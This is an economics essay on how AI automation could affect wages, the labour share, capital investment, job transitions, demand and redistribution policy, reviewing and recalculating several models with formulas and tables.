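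Thompson and colleagues question two other assumptions. For some work, being human is part of what customers pay for, as in sport, where people watch athletes for the human struggle. If people want more of such work as they get richer, it may become a bottleneck that computers cannot remove, and wages there could rise with output. Restrepo's conclusion about the labour share would then be too pessimistic. Thompson and colleagues also think constant returns may be too strong an assumption if growth depends on scarce materials such as rare earths, in which case Restrepo's conclusion about wages would be too optimistic.

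### The labour share that maximises the wage

Autor and Kausik argue from data that a falling labour share has already been good for pay. They assume technology can change the labour share, λ (lambda), and ask which value gives the highest wage. The wage is λ times output per worker. A lower λ gives workers a smaller share of output but may raise output per worker, since automation lets the economy make better use of its capital. With constant returns to scale, output per worker depends only on λ and capital per worker, k, so the λ that gives the highest wage depends only on k.

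The Cobb-Douglas form makes this concrete. With output per worker of k^(1−λ),

w = λk^(1−λ)

ln w = ln λ + (1−λ) ln k

The slope of ln w with respect to λ is 1/λ − ln k, which is zero at

λ* = 1/ln k

A fall in the labour share raises the wage while the share is above the value at which the wage is highest, and lowers it once the share is below that value. With k = 8, that value is 48%. A fall in the labour share from two thirds to 48% would raise the wage by 6%, from 1.33 to 1.42.

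Autor and Kausik apply a slightly more general formula to the United States, Japan and ten European countries, and estimate that the labour share is above its wage-maximising value in all twelve. For the United States, where they have 66 years of data, a 1% fall in the labour share raises the wage by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose on average from 1995 to 2021, and they estimate that this slowed wage growth by 6%.

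However, the formula gives different answers for the same economy when capital is measured in different units. If we use units a thousand times smaller, k becomes 8,000 and the best labour share drops from 48% to 11%. If we use units four times larger, k becomes 2 and 1/ln k is 1.44. A labour share cannot exceed 1, so the formula then implies that any fall in it lowers the wage.

The American estimate has the same weakness. With a labour share of about 62%, a figure of 2.4 corresponds to roughly $200 of capital for each hour worked in a year. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars, the 200 becomes 0.2, and the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that a 1% fall in the labour share lowers the wage by 2% instead of raising it by 2.4%. The regression cannot show which result is right, because Autor and Kausik subtract the term (1−λ) ln k from output before estimating. The 16% contribution to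 wage growth depends on the same term.

The units matter because changing the exponent has no effect on output when k equals 1, so choosing a unit means choosing the amount of capital per worker at which automation neither raises nor lowers output. In a task model, the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's cost takes the place of k. With capital held constant, automation then raises the wage if the machine costs less than e^(−1/λ) times as much as the worker, which is the earlier 22% when λ is two thirds. A figure of $200 of capital per hour would therefore mean that the next machines cost about half a percent as much as the people they replace. Some software may be that cheap, but there is no reason to expect it of automation in general.

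The theorem itself does not depend on units, because it applies to whatever relationship between λ and output holds in reality. Automation is also still more likely to raise wages when capital is more plentiful, and therefore cheaper relative to labour. Autor and Kausik add that their argument assumes competition. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too, with no rise in productivity to offset the loss.

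### Land, energy and the very long run

All the optimistic results in this section assume that doubling labour and capital doubles output. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that this will eventually stop being true. Production also needs land and energy, which investment cannot expand indefinitely. Barnett writes output as

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

where W is land and the three exponents add up to one. If AI systems count as workers and the economy multiplies labour and capital by n, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c).

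In Barnett's view, AI systems may at first multiply faster than railways, factories and other physical capital, which would push wages down. But more AI systems also mean more researchers, and faster innovation could raise wages for many years. Innovation must eventually slow, because physics limits productivity. Productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett expects scarce resources to drive wages down once innovation fades.

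Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger put a floor under wages, because the population shrank when pay fell below subsistence, the amount people needed to live. AI systems that can do the same work as people remove this floor if they need less energy than a human body. They might also compete with farms for land, which would make food more expensive. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, by 2045, and a two in three chance that they do so within 100 years. These are personal judgements, not results of the model.

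One host of the podcast published by Empiricrafting was more hopeful, giving a 70% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI arrives than they are today. The host raised this to 71% after discussing Restrepo's paper. The other host declined to give a number because too much depends on the transition.

In Barnett's view, comparative advantage does not protect wages. Even if AI is better at everything, people can still gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading. But this guarantees only that they are better off than they would be without trade, and their work may still pay too little to buy food.

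How fast scarcity lowers the wage depends on how easily other inputs can replace land and energy. Suppose the owners of land and energy receive 5% of income today. In Barnett's Cobb-Douglas form, this share never changes and the wage falls slowly. If the share rises as resources become scarcer, the wage can collapse. The table compares Barnett's form with one in which the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is one half.

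| Growth in labour and capital | Wage, elasticity of 1 (Barnett's form) | Wage, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | −11% | −52% |
| 100-fold | −21% | −97% |

With an elasticity of 1, productivity growth of only 0.9% a year keeps the wage constant when labour and capital grow by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios. With an elasticity of one half, the same growth in labour and capital would reach the last row of the table after 28 years, and productivity would then have to grow many times faster to keep the wage constant. The share of income that resource owners receive today is little help in determining which case applies, because both start from the same 5%.

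Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, but adds that even if it did not, the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. Workers who own land could use the income from it to make up for lower pay, but those who own none could not.

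## Which frictions slow a real transition, and do they protect wages?

In most of the calculations so far, firms can rearrange capital and workers instantly. Real firms own equipment that they cannot turn into robots, new capital takes years to build, and people who lose a job need time to find another. These frictions all slow the transition, but they don't all help workers. A delay in building robots keeps wages up for a while, but a shortage of the capital that people work with lowers them.

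### Equipment that cannot become robots

When robots are eight times as productive as they need to be to break even (x = 8), the wage halves on the day they arrive because firms immediately convert more than half of their equipment into robots. Suppose instead that firms cannot convert equipment and keep using it until it wears out. Households still save 20% of output, and 5% of all capital wears out each year.

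On the first day, a unit of capital would earn 67% a year as a robot and only 8.3% as ordinary equipment. All saving therefore goes into robots, and nobody replaces worn-out equipment. A unit of robots does the work of half a person in this example, so for each worker, t years after robots arrive,

equipment E = 8e^(−0.05t)

yearly change in robots M = 0.2Y − 0.05M

output Y = E^(1/3) (1 + M/2)^(2/3)

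Robots become less profitable as they multiply, and the remaining equipment becomes more profitable as it gets scarcer. Once the two returns are equal, at 33.3%, saving goes into both and the economy behaves as it would have without the friction.

| Years after robots arrive | Wage | Output per worker | Labour share | Output per worker if firms could convert equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 2.00 | 67% | 3.33 |
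| 1 | −8% | 2.23 | 55% | 3.42 |
| 5 | −29% | 3.05 | 31% | 3.80 |
| 10 | −44% | 3.85 | 19% | 4.30 |
| 13 | −50% | 4.20 | 16% | 4.62 |
| 20 | −50% | 4.97 | 13% | 5.44 |

The wage falls to half its old level in just under 13 years and stays there. Ordinary wage growth of 1.5% a year would offset little of the 8% fall in the first year. But the decline is gradual, so each worker loses about four years' worth of pay at the old wage over that time, about two and a half years' worth less than if the wage had halved at once.

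Most of the decline in the wage comes from the robots, so replacing old machines on time would not have prevented it. After five years, the stock of equipment has shrunk by 22%, which by itself lowers the wage by 8%. By then, robots do the work of 1.14 people for every human worker, and sharing the equipment with them lowers the wage by another 22%.

Faster investment shortens the delay. If the high return on robots led households to save 30% of output, the wage would halve in about nine years. Less capable robots lower wages less, but still quickly. With x = 2, the full fall of 21% takes about eight years.

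### When capital is slow to arrive

In this example, a shortage of capital helps workers because it slows the adoption of robots, but it hurts them if the new technology spreads anyway. Software can take over office work long before the economy has built the extra capital the change requires, and firms then bid capital away from the workers who use it.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies this case for the United States up to 2030. As in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. AI takes over or assists with a growing fraction of tasks along a path fixed in advance, and firms keep using it as long as it costs less than a person.

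The elasticity of capital supply determines how much capital arrives. It is the percentage by which the capital stock rises when the rental rate rises by one percent. If it is infinite, the rental rate never changes, and workers receive the whole gain in productivity, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem. If it is zero, the stock cannot respond at all. For small changes, with workers receiving 60% of income,

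change in the wage ≈ (fraction of tasks done with AI × gain per task) − 2/3 × change in the rental rate

Barro derives the same link between wages, the rental rate and productivity. For example, if AI does 12% of tasks with a gain of 0.45 log points per task, each of those tasks costs 36% less. The wage would be about 5.5% higher if the rental rate did not move. With an elasticity of 3, the rental rate rises by 4.6% and the wage by only 1.9%.

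Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 3 throughout their main scenarios. This is half the long-run elasticity of about 6 implied by Moll and colleagues' model of household wealth, which takes decades to settle. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose a fairly high figure because they expect most of the new capital to be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. Households in the Solow model respond much less. In the earlier example of automating one more percent of tasks, their capital rose by 1% in the long run while the rental rate rose by 3%, an elasticity of one third.

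### Why mediocre machines are the dangerous kind

There is a break-even elasticity of capital supply, below which AI lowers the average wage. Let ψ (psi) be the fraction of AI use that replaces people, with the rest making them more productive. Let ρ (rho) be the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one, and a the gain per task in log points. With the income shares and the elasticity between tasks given above, the formula becomes

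break-even elasticity ≈ [ψ × ((1−ρ)/a − 0.5) − 0.1] / 0.6

The gain a is in the denominator because a small saving adds little output to make up for the pay that moves to capital, as with robots just past break-even.

The formula is an approximation for small changes and is too optimistic for large ones. The table compares it with the thresholds that the paper's exact equations give when workers can move freely between jobs. The first three rows use the settings of the paper's three scenarios. In the last two rows, AI does 12% of tasks.

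| | AI use that replaces people | New tasks per automated task | Cost saving per task | Break-even elasticity, formula | Break-even elasticity, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 50% | 0.5 | 26% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Substantial scenario | 75% | 0.25 | 36% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Extreme scenario | 90% | 0 | 55% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Replacement only, good machines | 100% | 0 | 36% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Replacement only, mediocre machines | 100% | 0 | 18% | 7.3 | 9.0 |

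With an elasticity of 3, the average wage rises in all three scenarios. It would fall by about 1% in the fourth row and 4% in the fifth, although output rises by around a tenth in both. In the fourth row, the wage narrowly avoids falling under the formula but falls under the exact equations.

If the capital stock could not grow, a machine that only replaces people would have to do the task for less than about 19% of what a worker costs in order to raise wages. The earlier figure of 22% comes from the same rule with a labour share of two thirds instead of 60%.

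In another test, Korinek and colleagues combine the pace of AI from their substantial scenario with 90% replacement, no new tasks and a capital supply elasticity of 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. To keep the incomes of office and professional workers at the level they would have reached without AI, the government would have to transfer 84% of the GDP gain to them.

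### How much capital would have to arrive?

The elasticity matters most if AI advances quickly. In the extreme scenario, the average wage can be nearly a third higher or about a tenth lower than it would be without AI, depending on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Capital stock, extreme scenario | Labour share, extreme scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario | Average wage, substantial scenario |
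|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +34% | 41% | −9.2% | −1.6% |
| 3 | +56% | 45% | +9.7% | +2.1% |
| 6 | +67% | 47% | +18.3% | +3.7% |
| No limit | +82% | 49% | +30.1% | +5.6% |

The capital stock in the second row is hard to believe. Without AI, capital is worth about three and a half years of GDP, so a stock 56% larger requires extra capital worth nearly two years of GDP. Building it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take over half of GDP each year on top of normal investment. Even the first row requires an extra third of GDP a year. Foreign savings could pay for part of this, but other countries would presumably want to build the same machines.

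Suppose instead that extra investment is 10% of GDP a year, which would still be an enormous boom. Capital in 2030 is then about 10% above its normal path. If AI advances as fast as in the extreme scenario and workers move freely between jobs, the paper's equations imply an average wage about 30% below its no-AI path and GDP 11% above its own. The wage falls no further because capital has become so expensive that AI no longer costs less than people, and firms hand some tasks back to workers. Scarce capital therefore slows automation in this case, but only after wages have fallen a long way.

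The model leaves out another force that would make capital more expensive. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so they need a higher return to do it. Korinek and colleagues write that this could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it to a later version.

Faster research does not protect wages in this time frame either. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the resources that go into research by about a third, but new ideas accumulate so slowly that by 2030 they have made workers only 0.6% more productive than they would otherwise have been.

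### When workers have to change occupation

Most of the models discussed so far let people move to another task without delay or cost. Korinek and colleagues instead divide workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American workers, and AI affects tasks only in these occupations. The other group includes construction, cooking, driving and personal care.

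A displaced office worker can look for work in the other group, but in normal times an hour of searching there is 17% as effective as an hour within the worker's own group. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%, on the grounds that moving between groups is harder when many people try it at once and when the jobs do not exist yet.

The table gives the results for 2030. Output and wages are relative to a path without AI, on which the wage grows by about 1.7% a year.

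| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
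| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% in the final year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. Those still employed earn a few percent less than they did in mid-2026, before automation. With 21.5% fewer cognitive jobs as well, total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than it would have been without AI.

The other group gains because its work has become scarce. The economy produces a third more and needs more builders, cooks and care assistants, but few office workers manage to move into these jobs. If people could switch freely, everyone would earn the same, about 7% more than without AI. The barrier between occupations thus protects this group from competition and concentrates the loss on office workers.

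Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, since 45% of a GDP that is 32% larger is about 60% of GDP without AI. Tabarrok (2026) stresses this near-equality in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, but it depends on the elasticity of 3. The figures above imply that total labour income falls by about 17% with an elasticity of 1 and rises by about 17% with unlimited capital.

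All the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would compensate cognitive workers for their losses. They add that no government has ever made transfers this large in response to new technology.

Several simplifications may make these results too favourable to workers. The model assumes that a displaced manager who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once, and that layoffs do not reduce spending, so they cannot cause a recession. It also assumes that robotics will not advance quickly enough to affect physical work before 2030, and the 34% gain in the other occupations depends on this. If robots could do that work too, the economy would be close to the full-automation models, in which no group of workers becomes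 scarce.

### When wages are slow to fall

Wages adjust freely in the Solow model, but in practice employers rarely cut them. Base wages change about once a year, although people who lose their job and find another often accept 10 to 20% less pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that the wage in cognitive occupations closes half the gap between it and its market-clearing level each year. They also test other speeds in the extreme scenario.

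| Part of the gap left after a year | Wage in cognitive occupations | Wage in other occupations | Unemployment among cognitive workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42% | +70% | 2.6% | +37% |
| 50% | −12% | +34% | 17.9% | +32% |
| 75% | −3% | +26% | 21.7% | +31% |
| 90% | +3% | +21% | 24.0% | +29% |

The first row is closest to the Solow model. Almost all office workers keep an office job, but at little more than half the pay. In the last row, nearly a quarter of office workers are out of work, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI. Slow wage adjustment protects some workers' pay but puts others out of work, and it makes the economy smaller.

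They also make the average wage misleading. It rises from 1.6% above its no-AI path in the first row to 11.9% in the last because it covers only people with jobs. A rising average wage during a fast transition would therefore be weak evidence that workers were doing well.

### Do frictions slow growth more than wages?

If frictions slowed output growth a lot, they would also give everyone more time to adjust. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) presents a model that can be used to test whether frictions slow growth that much. In the model, investment in computing power increases the range of tasks AI can do, which raises world output, and part of that output pays for more computing power.

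Building capital quickly costs extra in this model. To add an amount I to a capital stock K within a year, the economy has to spend

I + I²/(2K)

Doubling the stock of machines in one year costs 50% more than the machines themselves, but adding 10% costs only 5% more, a far milder penalty than the one Berg and colleagues assume. The extra cost rises more steeply with the speed of construction for computing equipment. Users can also switch on a labour friction that prevents anyone from ever moving to a new task, which *GATE* presents as the worst case.

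In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that, with the model's standard settings, the world economy grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles together: workers could not change tasks, AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, and investors thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeded 30% a year around full automation. Both authors had expected the obstacles to slow growth more.

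This is better evidence about the model than about the world. In the model, a planner with perfect knowledge of the economy makes all investment decisions, and in the standard version the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Adding an obstacle to research and uncertainty among investors lowers AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still vastly more than real investors spend. Potlogea and Ho themselves find the standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. An economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI praised its treatment of computing but noted that its choice of capital adjustment costs is unexplained. The reviewer also pointed out that the model includes no new tasks and that the way people and AI complement each other never changes.

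The model also doesn't produce wages or interest rates, since a planner needs no prices, but its production function shows what the labour friction would do to pay. If AI allows the economy to do twice as much of each automated task as of each human one, then under the standard settings a worker who cannot leave an automated task adds about a third as much to output as a worker in a human task. If the economy does ten times as much of each automated task, the figure drops to about 2%. A friction that takes only a few points off economic growth can therefore leave some workers with almost no pay.

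### When retraining cannot keep up

The speed of automation can also change how many people are still working after the transition. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares economies that automate the same jobs at different speeds. Displaced workers wait for retraining, and the system can retrain only a certain fraction of those waiting each year. Some leave the workforce for good, and are more likely to do so when the queue is long and when the jobs available after retraining pay badly.

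Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. In the worst year, the fraction of the workforce that loses its job is a quarter of adoption's initial growth rate times the fraction of jobs that eventually disappear. If adoption initially grows by 20% a year and 35% of jobs eventually disappear, about 1.8% of the workforce loses its job in that year. Doubling the initial growth rate doubles this loss without increasing the capacity to retrain people.

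In Levy Yeyati's simulation, about 35% of jobs eventually disappear. The share of the workforce that permanently gives up looking for work is 8.5% with slow adoption and 16.5% with fast adoption. Wages in the remaining jobs fall further at first when adoption is fast, because retrained workers arrive sooner and compete for a fixed set of tasks. After about 33 years, wages are higher with fast adoption, because fewer people are left to compete for the jobs. In the long run, the wage is 15% below its old level with fast adoption and 20% below with slow adoption. Total pay is still about 3% lower with fast adoption.

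These wage figures are less reliable than the result about people who leave work. Levy Yeyati leaves out the effect of growing output on wages and acknowledges that this exaggerates their fall, but justifies it because income from AI is only a small share of total income early in the transition. The long-run figures, however, assume that machines have taken over 35% of jobs, and by then output should have risen considerably. In the full wage equation, output growth of about 41% would cancel the fall in wages in the slow case, and 29% would in the fast case.

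In this model, firms automate faster than is good for society because each ignores how its automation lengthens the queue for everyone else. This conclusion assumes that leaving the workforce permanently does much more harm than a spell of unemployment. If it does no more harm, the case for slowing down may disappear. More retraining capacity also makes faster automation acceptable, especially if governments build it before job losses peak. Firms that retrain their own staff shorten the queue for everyone.

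New tasks for people help in the same way, but there must be enough of them, however quickly they appear. If 35% of jobs disappear and everyone finds work in those that remain, pay returns to its old level only when new tasks have replaced all the lost work or output growth makes up the difference.

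## Can output and public consent hold up while wages fall?

In the Solow model, everyone works whatever the wage, households save the same share of income whoever earns it, and all saving becomes investment. These assumptions guarantee that automation makes the economy larger even when it makes workers poorer. If any of them is false, output can fall along with wages. Even if output holds up, somebody has to decide whether workers get part of the gain, and the model has no government or voters to make that decision.

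### When people stop working

Kaņepājs (2023), in *Beware profit driven automation that shrinks the economy*, pointed out that owners can profit from automation that reduces output. If workers receive 60% of income and owners 40%, owners as a group gain from replacing all workers unless output falls by more than 60%. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, modelled how automation could reduce output in an economy without competition, and criticised the common assumption that people work the same amount at any wage. In a later LessWrong post, *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, Barkan found that output could also fall with competition.

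The post uses the robot-only production line from the earlier sections, with a fixed stock of capital and a capital share of one half. Nobody works below a certain wage, the reservation wage. Above it, people work more as pay rises, up to a maximum. If the stock of capital, the reservation wage, the maximum amount of work and the productivity of the ordinary economy all equal 1, output depends on the productivity A of the robot-only line in three stages:

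- A below 0.207: Y = 0.414, because nobody uses the line
- A between 0.207 and 0.25: Y = 1/(4A) − 1 + A
- A above 0.25: Y = A, because nobody works

| Productivity of the robot-only line | Wage | Work, as a share of the maximum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.207 | 1.21 | 17% | 0.414 |
| 0.23 | 1.09 | 8% | 0.317 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.414 | nobody works | 0 | 0.414 |

In the second stage, capital moves to the robot-only line, the wage falls and people leave their jobs. Output falls by 40% while the line becomes only 21% more productive. Output returns to its old level when the line is twice as productive as when firms first used it. Capital owners earn more throughout.

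Barkan chose these values for simplicity, not as a forecast. If people start out working half of the maximum, output falls by about 8%, still twice the fall in American GDP in the 2008 recession. The two cases differ mainly in how strongly people react to pay. In the first, a 1% wage cut initially reduces work by almost 5%, and in the second by 1%. This number is the elasticity of labour supply, and most estimates of it are about one half or lower.

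The robot economy from the earlier sections, where robots work alongside people, shows how much the elasticity matters. The wage there does not depend on the number of workers, so each person who stops working lowers output by exactly one wage. The table gives the share of workers who can stop working before output falls below its pre-robot level. As before, x is the productivity of robots relative to break-even.

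| x | Wage | Output if everyone keeps working | Share who can stop before output falls below its old level | Elasticity of labour supply at which this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −3% | +0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| 2 | −21% | +6% | 11% | 0.5 |
| 4 | −37% | +26% | 62% | 2.1 |
| 8 | −50% | +67% | everyone | none |

When robots are just past break-even, almost any reaction to lower pay shrinks the economy. At x = 8, output would be a third higher than before even if nobody worked. Output is therefore at risk mainly while machines are mediocre.

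GDP also leaves out the value of free time, so someone who quits because the new wage is not worth the effort loses less than the fall in output suggests. But the loss is real in the other cases Barkan gives for a reservation wage, where people may earn too little to live on or a legal minimum wage may stop firms from hiring them.

In the comments, one reader objected that the result depends on the fixed capital stock, so it matters mostly for a very fast transition. The same reader expected people who see automation coming to work more, so that they have savings when their labour loses its value. Barkan agreed that this could happen and added that people might also work more to keep up their consumption as wages drop, but only as long as they can live on the wage. The reader also thought the model understates the harm to workers because it lets the old way of producing continue alongside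 the new one. Both need land, the reader argued, and once robots use land better, firms have no reason to leave any for the old kind of production.

### When workers do the saving

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), in *Robots Are Us*, describe a slower way for output to fall. As in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, investment comes out of young people's wages, so lower wages eventually reduce the capital stock.

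The economy produces "corn", which stands for everything machines can make, and "prayer", which stands for services that need people. Making corn takes capital and computer code, and skilled workers write the code. Automation means that code lasts longer. At first no code survives from one generation to the next, and then 70% of it does, so a company has to replace only about 1% of its code each year. This starts a boom because it makes programmers' work worth more. As old code piles up, demand for new code falls, and programmers move into prayer, where they push down pay.

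The outcome depends on how much of their income young people save.

| Change from the start | Young people save 20% | Young people save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income, at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income, long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wage, long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital, long run | −65% | −36% |
| Interest rate, long run | +110% | +78% |

In the first column, the labour share falls from 75% to 57.5%. People who are young when the change comes gain the equivalent of 14% of lifetime consumption, while those born much later lose 16.5%. Capital shrinks partly because wages are lower and partly because savers put money into old code instead of machines.

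Low saving alone does not cause the fall in output. Benzell and colleagues note that output would not fall if families planned for their descendants as they do for themselves, because the higher interest rate would then make them save more. Nor would it fall if capital and code were perfect substitutes. In Berg and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, only capitalists save. Real economies lie between the two models, since workers save for their pensions but rich households save far more. A fall in output is thus less likely than Benzell and colleagues' simulation suggests, particularly as one period in their model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments time to react.

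Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, derive a simple condition for a version with one good. Better robots lower the wage but raise the return on savings. Later generations lose if

capital share / labour share > fraction of pay that young people save

where the shares are those of the firms that employ people. With a capital share of one third, later generations lose unless the young save at least half of their pay. The people who gain most are those who earned the old wage and then retire on the new return.

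### Who buys the output?

Wages also pay for most of what households buy. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks what happens when income moves to people who already have all they want. In Imas's example, 100 workers on an island catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have nothing to spend. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

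Imas turns this into a short calculation. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners 20%, so with a labour share of 60% the average is 62%. Some spending, here 38, does not depend on income. Output is whatever people buy:

Y = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

If the labour share drops to 5%, the average share of extra income that people spend falls to 23.5%. Lower prices raise the spending that does not depend on income to 40, so output is 40 / 0.765, or about 52. This result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. With Imas's figure of a 5% increase, output drops once the labour share is below 57%. If cheaper goods instead more than doubled the spending that does not depend on income, output would rise even with a labour share of zero.

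The standard reply is that owners save the income they don't spend, interest rates fall, and firms borrow the savings to buy machines. The Solow model builds this in by making investment equal to saving. Imas accepts the reply in principle but notes that interest rates may not be able to fall far enough. In a version with investment, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to over 50%. Without that increase, output falls to 37.

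The robot economy with x = 8 would need an even larger shift. If output before robots was 100, workers earned 67, owners earned 33, and households invested 20. If workers spent all they earned, owners consumed 13. With robots, output is 167 and workers can buy 33, so owners have to consume or invest the other 133. If owners' consumption stayed at 13, investment would have to reach 72% of output.

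But investment is unusually attractive in that economy, because a unit of capital earns 33.3% a year instead of 8.3%. The return on capital also rises whenever better technology lowers wages, by Barro's identity. Demand is weak only when firms find too few investments worth making. Falling wages and weak demand are therefore unlikely to be severe at the same time, unless firms expect so few customers that they do not invest despite the high return.

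*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend all their income and rich households value wealth for its own sake. If the central bank does not react to automation, demand falls, firms cut investment and unemployment rises, even though productivity is higher. If it keeps everyone employed, output booms, at first because firms invest heavily. After some years, workers' consumption also rises, because the gain in output more than makes up for their smaller share.

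The central bank faces an obstacle at each stage. Early on, full employment requires lower real wages, and since employers rarely cut pay, prices have to rise. Later, once the investment boom has passed, demand may be so weak that only a negative interest rate would keep everyone employed, and central banks can hardly set rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump. So far the investment has come first, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that the AI boom has supported demand.

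Imas similarly judges that weak demand could slow growth, but that output would fall only if automation were almost complete, rich people found nothing new to buy, and governments did nothing.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms will automate too much even if they all foresee the loss of customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the loss of that worker's spending is spread across all firms in the industry. With 10 firms, each bears a tenth of the loss it causes. Suppose a machine costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. In a market with very many firms, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

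This result depends on money leaving the industry. In the basic version, owners spend nothing there, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the excess remains when owners spend some of their income there. The argument is weaker for a whole economy, because money that leaves one industry usually buys goods or machines from another.

### How much would it take to compensate workers?

If output does rise as the x = 8 example implies, the wage bill falls from 67 to 33 and capital income rises from 33 to 133. Giving workers a quarter of capital income, or 33, would restore their old income and leave owners with 100, three times what they had. Owners also have to spend 20 a year replacing worn-out capital, and the transfer takes 29% of the capital income left after that expense.

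The tax rate on capital income needed to keep workers at their old income falls as capital builds up. With Solow's saving rule, it is 14% after twenty years and 7% after fifty. To give workers two thirds of output, as before, the transfer would have to start at 58% of capital income and rise towards two thirds.

Weaker robots would also require close to a quarter of capital income, 26% when x = 2 and 29% when x = 4. But owners would have to give up much more of their gain when robots are weaker: a third when x = 8, 49% when x = 4, 70% when x = 2 and 95% when x = 1.1. Owners of mediocre robots therefore have little reason to agree.

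Whether the transfer reduces saving depends on who saves. The table assumes that each group keeps saving the same fraction of its income. Saving of 20 is enough to replace worn-out capital.

| Who saves | Saving before robots | With robots, no transfer | With robots and the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 20% of income | 20 | 33 | 33 |
| Owners only, 60% of their income | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Workers only, 30% of their income | 20 | 10 | 20 |

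In the second row, the transfer slows growth, but saving is still three times its old level. In the third, it prevents the decline that Benzell and colleagues describe. Sachs and colleagues prove a similar result for their model. If the government taxes retired people's capital income and gives the young exactly what they lost in wages, saving does not change and every generation is better off than without robots.

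A tax on capital income could also make people save a smaller fraction of their income. But after a 25% tax, capital would still earn 25% a year before depreciation, three times its return before the robots. The larger risk is that owners move their capital to a country without the tax, where it would earn 33%. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on similar taxes or restrict capital movement.

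At home, people who own little capital would win a simple vote, since anyone with less than a third of the average amount loses from robots. But the transfer is a fifth of output, more than twice the 9% of GDP that Korinek and colleagues calculate for displaced office workers in their extreme scenario. It would also exceed many governments' revenue. A state that taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 10% would collect 23 both before and after the robots, although output rises by 67%. With x = 2, its revenue would fall by 9% while output rose by 6%.

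Each year of delay in starting a transfer costs workers half a year of their pre-robot pay, and a late transfer may also be harder to obtain. Before robots, a general strike would have cut output in this model to zero. Just after robots arrive, it would cut output by 20%, and fifty years later by 6.5%. Workers would still have their votes, but they would have lost most of their power to stop production. If workers are the only savers, delay also shrinks the economy's capital, by about 11% in five years.

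### Taxing capital, slowing automation or spreading ownership

The simplest comparison is on the first day of the x = 8 economy, with old output again at 100.

| Policy | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, no policy | 167 | 33 | 133 |
| Quarter of capital income goes to workers | 167 | 67 | 100 |
| Half of robots' earnings goes to workers | 157 | 73 | 84 |
| Ban on robots | 100 | 67 | 33 |

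A ban gives workers no more than the capital tax does and costs the owners 67. The robot tax falls between the two. It makes firms use 3 units of robots per worker instead of 4.67, so each worker has more equipment and the wage falls by 37% instead of 50%. The tax lowers output by 5.5% and long-run growth from 1.7% to 1.3% a year.

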